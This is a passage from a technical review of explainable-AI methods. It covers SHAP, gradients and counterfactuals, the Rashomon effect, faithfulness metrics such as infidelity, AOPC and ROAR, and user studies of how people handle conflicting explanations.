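The theorem guarantees that misleading models exist, but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider an average case, using models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is a normally distributed random number. They calculate that at x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. Their calculation assumes that the baseline values average zero, but the stated result omits this condition. Without it, the proportion can be as low as about 1 per cent. This happens with n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.9, which meets the stated conditions, because the baseline is so close to the input.

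Their experiments are better evidence about real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and explained 20 test cases per dataset. They tried to infer from the attribution scores whether raising a feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and ran the model on 20 copies altered this way.

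SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one of minimum values. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, though not reliably. No method did much better than guessing on images, but those results are harder to interpret because the tests concerned single pixels, while the software estimated SHAP by masking groups of pixels.

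SHAP compares an input with a distant baseline, so one should not expect it to predict the effect of small changes, but people use it this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of cancer trials, took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results.

Their alternative is to choose the question first and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model relies on a feature, a user can sample n values near the current one and check whether the output ever changes. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε within a range of δ is

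sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For an effect of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect the effect with a probability of 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. That is still fewer than KernelSHAP needed in their tabular experiments, where 500 coalitions with 100 replacement rows each add up to 50,000 runs per explanation. The guarantee depends on knowing L, but the same knowledge would not rescue SHAP, since the impossibility result also holds for models with a limited rate of change.

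### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, assume that the user considers a certain class of models possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for her input eliminates every model with a different output for that input, and learning the explanation may eliminate more. They call an explanation informative if it also narrows what the remaining models can predict for other inputs. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of inputs, the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that was possible given the prediction alone.

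Whether an explanation passes this test depends mostly on what the user knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope | the slope is limited and can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| If-then rule (Anchors) | a tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
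| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | – | the model is a tree of any depth or a continuous function |

The last row differs from the one above it because if a counterfactual is known to be the closest, every input nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as she did. Search algorithms used in practice do not guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the closest.

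In the loan applicant's case, the gradient becomes useful if we assume a limit on how quickly it can change. Suppose her score is 3 and its slope in income is 1.5. If the slope can change by at most 1 per unit of income, raising her income from 2 to 2.5 must bring her score to between 3.625 and 3.875. Without that limit, the score could have a slope of 1.5 at an income of 2 and start falling almost immediately afterwards.

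An uninformative explanation can still be accurate. Shapley values recover each feature's contribution to an additive model exactly, but Günther and colleagues prove that they are uninformative if the model's components are trees of unlimited depth. Knowing the contributions at one input then guarantees nothing about any other input. Explaining more inputs does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

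This standard is strict because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A user may still have good reason to consider some behaviours unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic reasoning to future work. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation that restricts the model only in a tiny region counts as informative. In their view, an explanation must be informative to be reliable in high-stakes settings, but being informative is not sufficient. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging. They advise giving the recipient a guarantee along with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity or evidence that the gradient is stable around her input.

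### Identical predictions, different reasons

Everything so far concerns one fixed model. A bank usually could have trained many others that predict equally well, a situation known as the Rashomon effect. Suppose that its records contain each applicant's income twice, in fields x₁ and x₂ that are always equal and average zero in rescaled units. Three models use the two fields differently:

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
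|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give exactly these scores. The methods agree and describe each model correctly. But the explanations differ between models, even though the models make the same prediction for every applicant in the records. Their predictions would differ only if one of the fields contained a typing error.

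Conditional SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three models, so its explanations agree but do not show which field each model uses. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features are always equal, marginal SHAP is uninformative even for simple zero-mean step functions on a grid, because it also depends on the model's outputs for feature combinations that never occur.

Exact duplicates are rare, but correlated features are common. Caraker and colleagues prove that, under a condition explained below, no ranking of correlated features by overall importance can have all of these properties:

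- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

The condition is that, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete ranking must put one of the two features higher, and a stable ranking must put the same one higher for every model. Such a ranking contradicts the model that orders them the other way, so it is not faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof by computer in the language Lean. The theorem concerns global rankings, but the same argument applies to a single prediction whenever two models rank its features in opposite orders, as the first two models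 in the table do.

Correlation alone does not guarantee that the condition holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when the features are interchangeable, that is, when swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the class of models contains the swapped version of each model. Features with different effects on the outcome may have a stable order. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, pairs of retrained models disagreed about the order in 53 per cent of cases when the two effects were equal and in none when they differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.99, the models still disagreed in 48 per cent of cases when the effects differed by 1. The results conflict for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, where the models disagreed in 48 per cent of cases in one experiment and in none in another.

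The theorem adds little to its assumption, since a single ranking obviously cannot match two models that rank features differently. How often models differ in this way matters more, and Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example, a lender's model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. The lender might give a refused applicant either one as the main reason, depending on the random seed used in training.

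Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models, averaging their SHAP importances and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The notice would then describe income and the debt ratio as joint reasons. This explanation is stable, but most of the averaged models were not used to refuse the applicant. They acknowledge that explaining one model and explaining a class of models are separate goals.

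### How different are the reasons in practice?

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measured how often the choice of model changes the features a reader would notice in an explanation. The study compared four kinds of tree-based model with logistic regression, using only test cases where all five predicted the same class. Across 20 datasets, 76.8 per cent of pairs of explanations differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0 per cent had none of the three in common. When one model was tree-based and the other linear, 87.6 per cent of pairs differed in at least one of the three.

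Two lists of the top three features count as different even if the only change is that the fourth feature replaces the third. With 20 features, two random lists of three would differ 99.9 per cent of the time and have nothing in common 60 per cent of the time, so the explanations agreed far more often than they would by chance. The models were "prediction-equivalent" only in that they gave the same class for the case being explained. Unlike the three models with duplicate fields, they could give that case different probabilities and could classify other cases differently.

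Some of the differences would still matter to an auditor. On census income data, the main features in explanations of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model, were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation. In explanations of the logistic regression, they were education, sex and age. An audit for sex discrimination might therefore flag only one of the models, although both made the same predictions for the 200 people examined.

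The study attributes the differences to the type of model. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear one. But the study used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, on the tree-based models and KernelSHAP on the linear ones, so part of the gap may come from the explanation method. With LIME applied to both types on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In another test, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, which the study takes as proof that randomness in training explains none of the differences. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the different seeds probably produced the same model.

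Randomness in training affects the explanations of neural networks. *Signal or noise?* reports that attribution maps for the same heart recordings had an average correlation of just 0.52 across accurate networks that differed only in their random seed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the data or the pattern of dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They compared explanations for pairs of networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the top features, while on images the three sources differed less in their effect.

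Low agreement in such tests does not prove that two networks work differently inside, because part of the variation may come from the attribution methods themselves. Apicella and colleagues limit their conclusions to the evidence from those methods. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even an exact explanation describes only one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models.

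### What agreement is evidence of

Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that their explanations are reliable if the methods are nearly the same, like the gradient and SmoothGrad. Methods can also share a property that leads readers to the same mistake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose that repayment depends on an applicant's savings, but the bank knows only her account balance and how much of it she is holding for someone else. The best model subtracts the held money from the balance. All the methods will then correctly report that the held money matters to the model, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that people who hold money for others repay less often.

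Agreement is even weaker evidence of reliability when someone has produced it deliberately. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to make the gradient and Integrated Gradients agree, so those networks no longer provide an independent test of the two methods. Günther and colleagues also cite several studies showing that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations.

Agreement between different models is evidence that an explanation does not depend on an arbitrary choice made in training. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the average was below 0.5. The study chose and tested these thresholds on the same datasets, so they may work less well elsewhere.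 A bank could use such a check before choosing a model to deploy, but the check would not show whether the explanation describes that model correctly.

Agreement is most informative about a single model when the methods could easily have disagreed. Interactions and curvature usually make occlusion, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input give different scores, so close agreement among all four suggests that the model has little of either between the baseline and the input. This kind of simplicity is roughly what makes explanations informative, but agreement does not prove that the model has it. All four methods give income a score of 3 under model A, and they would still do so if the model were changed to deduct 2 points at incomes above 2.4, because none of them tests incomes above the applicant's own. The bank would have to run the model at an income of 2.5 to find out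 how that income would change the applicant's result.

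## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

Running the loan model at an income of 2.5 answers one question about one applicant. Researchers have turned checks like this into general tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Most of these tests change the input, run the model again and compare the new output with what the explanation implies. Like the explanation methods, the tests often give conflicting results, so the explanation that scores best can depend on the test used.

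### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations of how the model LayoutLMv3 sorts scanned documents into types such as letters and budgets. "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" were among the highest-scoring words for several unrelated types. The documents come from the tobacco industry, and the researchers suspect that the model may rely on such quirks of the dataset. An engineer who dismissed the explanations because those words seem irrelevant to a document's type could miss a flaw in the model.

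A plausible explanation can also be unfaithful. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture, produces maps that look much like those of several attribution methods, but its output does not depend on the network. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used one as a control for this reason in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

The method that seems best can depend on which of the two properties a test measures. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares two attribution methods on about 1,480 cases. One did slightly better on two metrics based on whether the highest-scoring features fall inside a region marked in advance as relevant, and the other on two metrics based on running the model on altered inputs.

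### Predicting the effect of a change

An attribution can be read as a prediction of how the output will respond when the input changes. Infidelity measures how wrong that prediction is:

infidelity(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

Here I is a change subtracted from the input, φ·I is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the second bracket is the actual drop. E is the average over many changes, and lower values are better. Since φ is multiplied by the size of the change, it has to be a score per unit. For the loan applicant at (2, 1), dividing each feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives (1.5, 2) for occlusion and (1, 1) for Shapley values. Her gradient, (1.5, 4), is already a score per unit.

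| Change to the applicant | Actual drop | Gradient predicts | Occlusion predicts | Shapley value predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Credit history to 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both to 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Credit history down by 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If the test removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0, the Shapley value 1 and the gradient 2. If it removes both features together, the Shapley value has an infidelity of 0 and occlusion 4. The gradient is best for very small changes. Each method does best on the test that resembles its definition, as Han and colleagues also found on their life-expectancy network. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the same point about language models. If a test sets features to zero and measures the change in probability,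 then in theory no method can beat one that also scores features by setting them to zero.

A related metric, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of features and calculates the correlation between the resulting drops in the model's output and the sums of the removed features' scores. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, an attribution that doubles every true effect still gets a perfect correlation.

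### Removing features and keeping them

Some explanations only name a set of important features, called a rationale, without scoring them. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two metrics for rationales R in 2020:

rationale sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A good rationale has a low score for rationale sufficiency, meaning that the rationale alone preserves the output, and a high score for comprehensiveness, meaning that the output depends on the rationale. Both measures are simpler than the measures of necessity and sufficiency by Mothilal and colleagues, which require a search for counterfactuals.

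Suppose that a film review contains the words "enjoyable", "not" and "bad", and that a model gives these probabilities that it is positive:

| Words left in the review | Probability |
|---|---|
| enjoyable, not, bad | 1.0 |
| enjoyable | 0.8 |
| not | 0.2 |
| enjoyable, bad | 0.8 |
| not, bad | 0.9 |

The rationale "enjoyable" has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the rationale "not" has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Lower sufficiency is better, so "enjoyable" ranks first on this measure. Removing "enjoyable" leaves "not bad" and gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.1, while removing "not" gives 0.2. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so "not" ranks first here. The word "enjoyable" is nearly enough by itself to produce the prediction, but removing it changes little because "not bad" supports the same prediction.

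*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, contains an example in which infidelity also conflicts with both rationale metrics. The model has four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For the rationale metrics, the rationale is the two highest-scoring features.

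| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Rationale sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The top explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature individually, yet it is the worst of the three on both rationale metrics. The model is also ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

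Deletion curves test a whole ranking instead of one set. The tester removes features from the highest-ranked to the lowest and records the output after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals and L is the number of steps, the area over the curve is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], summed from k = 0 to L

Removing features in the order given by a faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a higher AOPC is better. For the loan applicant, removing income first takes her score from 3 to 0 and leaves it there, for an AOPC of (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. Removing credit history first takes it to 1 and then 0, for an AOPC of 5/3. Ranking income first therefore scores higher, but Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all rank it first, so AOPC cannot distinguish between them. The switching point that Ramon and colleagues used is the step on the perturbation curve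 at which the predicted class changes.

An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores the highest-ranked ones first. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the ranking with the best insertion curve also gives the best set of features of every size, provided that each best set contains all the smaller ones. The film review probably breaks this condition. The best single word to keep is "enjoyable", but the best pair is "not bad", unless "enjoyable" and "not" together score more than 0.9. If the best pair is "not bad", no ranking can give both the best single word and the best pair.

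Møller and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce attributions with good insertion curves. Its results on those curves are therefore not independent evidence of faithfulness, so the researchers also used other tests, including one that randomises the model.

### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Deletion tests assume that the output falls because information has been removed. But a photograph full of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent.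 Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", makes this second training run part of the procedure:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
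3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times over, and average its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels.

One test removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. The faster it falls, the better the method. On three image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients did much better. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients themselves, did worse than a single gradient.

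These results concern new networks, not the one that the attributions describe. If a bank's records contain income twice and the model uses only the first field, removing that field and retraining will not lower accuracy, because the new model can use the second. The correct attribution would therefore score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed. ROAR also cannot judge a single explanation, because it measures a network's accuracy on a whole dataset.

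Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the other 12 features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in this order, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until only the four informative features were left. But their formula also adds shares of one common noise term to all 16 features. A linear model can use the 12 to cancel that noise in the other four, just as the model of account balances subtracted the money held for someone else. The original model therefore almost certainly did rely on the 12 features, and the test without retraining gave the correct result. ROAR is suited to studying the data, because it shows which features carry information that a new model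 could use.

Retraining can introduce errors. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the work that introduced ROAD, a later test, showed that deleted regions can reveal the class in this way. ROAD avoids retraining and fills the gaps with estimated pixel values. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to the blurriness of attribution maps, so a method's result may partly reflect how smooth its maps are.

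An easier precaution is to choose the replacement value carefully. Saifullah and colleagues replaced between 10 and 80 per cent of the words, positions or image patches in their documents at random and measured how much each candidate value reduced the model's accuracy. They kept the values that reduced it least, such as the average image for pictures and a special masking symbol for words. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from unrealistic inputs. But a replacement that leaves some of the information in place, such as a slight blur, would also reduce accuracy very little.

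### Randomised models and known answers

Another check alters the model instead of the input. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing anything the model learned. An edge detector fails this test because its map stays exactly the same. A variant retrains the model on data with shuffled labels. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a formula that turned the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass.

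If researchers build the model themselves, they can compare an explanation with how the model actually works. Han and colleagues' model recovery test does this with linear models. Such tests avoid the problem of unrealistic inputs, but the tester still has to decide what counts as the right answer. For the linear loan model, it could be either the weights or the contributions.

Success on a simple model also may not carry over to a complicated one. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create images with known true attribution maps, using rules borrowed from tests of human visual reasoning. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not predict what happened with larger networks and real photographs. Known-answer tests are therefore better at ruling methods out than at showing that they work.

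### How reliable are the tests?

Tomsett and colleagues were among the first to evaluate the tests used to check explanations. They borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before asking whether it measures the right thing. A test must be consistent to be trusted, but consistency is not enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

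They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and applied four attribution methods and an edge detector. They then scored the maps with AOPC and with a version of faithfulness correlation that removes one pixel at a time. To measure consistency between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

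Alpha is 1 if a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order for every image, and 0 if the order is random. The paper also checked whether different metrics gave similar scores to the same maps.

The metrics had a high variance and could be unreliable for individual images. The results depended on details such as whether removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or a random one, and the metrics did not all measure the same notion of faithfulness. The experiment used a single small network. Reliable metrics could also produce a low alpha if the best attribution method differs from image to image, but a method's average result would then be a poor guide to the quality of its map for any particular image.

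Saifullah and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 13 explanation methods, 17 metrics, four document models and eight datasets. Five metrics, including AOPC, faithfulness correlation and rationale sufficiency, ranked the methods in similar orders. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test of whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in ranked order. A little noise is enough to produce a no, so nearly every explanation got the same result. Infidelity gave almost identical values to every method except the two based on attention weights. The researchers consider both metrics unsuitable for this setting.

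The agreement among the other metrics is only limited reassurance, because they all removed the same words and patches and used the same replacement values as the explanation methods. This gives an advantage to occlusion, which scored as the most faithful method overall. Infidelity instead added noise directly to the inputs, which may be why it did not agree with them. The correlations also compare how the metrics rank methods across whole datasets, so two metrics could still disagree about a single explanation.

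On single explanations, metrics can disagree very often. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that language models had written for their own answers. One metric averages three checks:

- whether the model can answer questions about the explanation by using the explanation
- whether its answer changes when the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer
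- whether it reports a lack of information once the words it named as important have gone

For the other metric, the explanation is edited as little as possible to make it support a different answer. The explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer when shown the edited version in a new session.

On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with written explanations, the metrics gave opposite results for 48 per cent of the explanations on average, ranging from 36 per cent for Mistral-7B to 54 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The average across six datasets was 50 per cent.

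Part of this comes from the cut-off Dhaini and colleagues chose for the averaged score. They called an explanation faithful if its score reached the threshold for the top quarter, so a different cut-off would have produced a different rate. But on ECQA, the metrics agreed only about as often as they would by chance. An average of 104 of the 310 explanations passed only the averaged metric and 46 passed only the other, so the metrics disagreed on about 48 per cent of cases. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that imbalance would disagree on roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

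The four models date from 2024, and stronger ones might give different results. More fundamentally, both metrics rely on showing the model an edited explanation. If the model follows the edited text, this proves that the text can influence its answer, but it doesn't prove that the original explanation describes how the model reached its original answer. Dhaini and colleagues accept that the metrics do not reveal the model's hidden reasoning, and they advise against treating any single metric as the truth.

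### Does the purpose decide which test is right?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that most of these conflicts are not errors of measurement. In their framework, three choices define a test: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

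where ν supplies the comparisons, ℓ assesses each one and A combines the assessments, for example by averaging them. They rewrite eight published metrics in this form, six of which appear above:

| Test | Inputs to compare | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | randomly altered copies | output changes by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features removed | larger drops for sets with higher scores | correlation |
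| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | output falls | one comparison |
| Rationale sufficiency | only the rationale kept | output stays high | one comparison |
| Deletion curve | top features removed step by step | output falls | average |
| Insertion curve | top features restored step by step | output is high | average |

ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model. Tests that search for counterfactuals do not fit either, because they run the model to decide which inputs to compare.

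An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and most explanations do not state one. The rationale "enjoyable" might mean that this word is enough for a positive verdict, which is nearly true, or that the verdict depends on it, which is nearly false. Rationale sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second. Both tests are correct, so choosing between them requires saying what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues base the choice on what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves. They apply this approach to the notices that lenders send to refused applicants. Sarpong and Commey likewise write that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

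Other researchers are more critical. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some faithfulness metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and social networks.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A metric that gives nearly every explanation a score of zero, as monotonicity did on the scanned documents, is useless whatever the user needs. But a perfectly consistent metric can still test a claim that nobody made. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish how reliably a test measures something from whether it measures the right thing, and they concentrate on the second.

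The framework's formal conditions exclude very few tests. They would allow a test that gives an explanation a high score when removing its features changes nothing. That test would be absurd for a list of the principal reasons for a refusal, but sensible for a list of features that the model supposedly ignores. Whether a test is suitable therefore depends entirely on its justification, and a developer who sees the results first can find a justification for whichever test gives the best result.

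### A procedure for testing an explanation

The evidence supports choosing a test that fits a stated claim, then checking that the test works. This could take six steps.

1. State the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. For the loan applicant, it might be that her credit history held her score down more than her income did, compared with an approved applicant at (3, 2).
2. Run the model on the inputs that bear most directly on the claim. With the approved applicant's income, her score rises from 3 to 4.5. With the approved applicant's credit history, it rises to 9. These two runs support the claim more clearly than an average over hundreds of random alterations would. Retraining is appropriate only if the claim is about the data and not about this model.
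3. Check that the altered inputs are realistic. If the model also collapses when the same number of features is replaced at random, the test cannot show which features mattered. Values from real cases are safer than zeros, and repeating the test with another replacement shows how much the result depends on that choice.
4. Fix the replacement values, the number of features and the way of combining results before looking at any scores. At least one test should alter the input differently from the explanation method under examination.
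5. Try the test on explanations that should fail, such as a random ranking, an edge map or an attribution computed from a network with random weights. Then try it on a small model for which the claim is known to be true. A test that cannot tell good explanations from bad ones here should be dropped.
6. Report the result for the prediction in question, and not only the average over a dataset. If two suitable tests disagree, report both results and the claim that each one tests.

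## What do people do with explanations, and do their decisions improve?

Few practitioners follow a testing procedure when explanations conflict. After interviewing data scientists, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations in a second study and asked which ones they would rely on. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and twelve were data scientists or engineers in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also been interviewed.

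### Choosing between two explanations

Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network's predictions, with scores for all seven features. Participants were told to assume that the network had correctly rated the defendant as high risk. They first rated how much the two explanations agreed. If they saw any disagreement, they then chose one of the two methods or "it depends", and gave a reason.

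Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0 per cent. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases, so on average they chose a given method in about 31 per cent of its comparisons. Participants in industry chose KernelSHAP more often (80 per cent) than those in academia (60 per cent).

Participants' reasons for preferring one explanation had little to do with whether it described the network correctly. In 33 per cent of cases, they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published. In 32 per cent, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23 per cent they said that LIME and SHAP were the methods for tabular data. Han and colleagues' advice does not support that last rule, because they recommend LIME and SHAP only for yes-or-no features, and COMPAS also includes numerical ones.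 Intuition can also lead people to dismiss a useful warning. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data.

Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of their ratings. This is no estimate of how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues had picked pairs that disagreed strongly. (Their appendix states that they maximised the rank correlation, which would have had the opposite effect and is probably a slip.)

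The study's best-known figure, that 86 per cent of participants used personal heuristics or did not know how to resolve disagreements, represents 12 of 14 people, or just under half of all 25 participants. Nineteen people answered the final questions, which were about their own work, and 14 of them had noticed disagreements. Of those 14, seven relied on heuristics, such as picking a favourite method or the best-documented software, five had no method, and two used a metric such as faithfulness.

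### Using several explanations together

Outside data science, users may care less about such conflicts. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, two explanation methods listed the three main factors behind the alert. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other omitted it. For the second, both included it but ranked it differently.

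The clinicians were not very concerned about these discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and three of them said that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews provide no evidence about false alarms, when clinicians most need a reason to doubt the model. The clinicians were also giving opinions about a desktop prototype rather than making decisions about patients.

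Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, observed more closely how people reason with several explanations. Nine people without training in machine learning looked at an application for a higher credit-card limit. They saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation and a set of response curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature varied. At first they saw one explanation at a time and had to answer four questions from it. No explanation contained the answers to all four, but participants often gave an answer anyway:

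| Question | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features mattered most? | supported | 7 of 9 inferred it wrongly | 9 of 9 inferred it wrongly |
| Did this feature's value help or hurt? | supported | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | supported |
| What could the applicant change? | 3 of 9 | supported | supported |

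The entries in the lower half of the first column reflect the mistake that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about. One participant reasoned that because three features had negative scores, their values must be too low and the applicant should raise them. Participants generally understood what an explanation did show.

The researchers then showed all three explanations side by side on a dashboard. Together, the explanations answered every question. Participants tended to anchor on the one they found most intuitive, treating the others as confirmation if they seemed to fit and otherwise disregarding them. One participant had inferred the most important features from the steepness of the response curves, and took the SHAP scores as proof that this was a valid way to read the curves. Another could not understand the SHAP scores and used only the curves. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation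 for each question did not reliably correct these misreadings either.

One version of a chatbot helped by first pointing out why the current explanation could not answer the question, then offering another. In an online experiment with 316 people, this version significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The experiment measured how well people understood the explanations, so we don't know whether they would also make better decisions.

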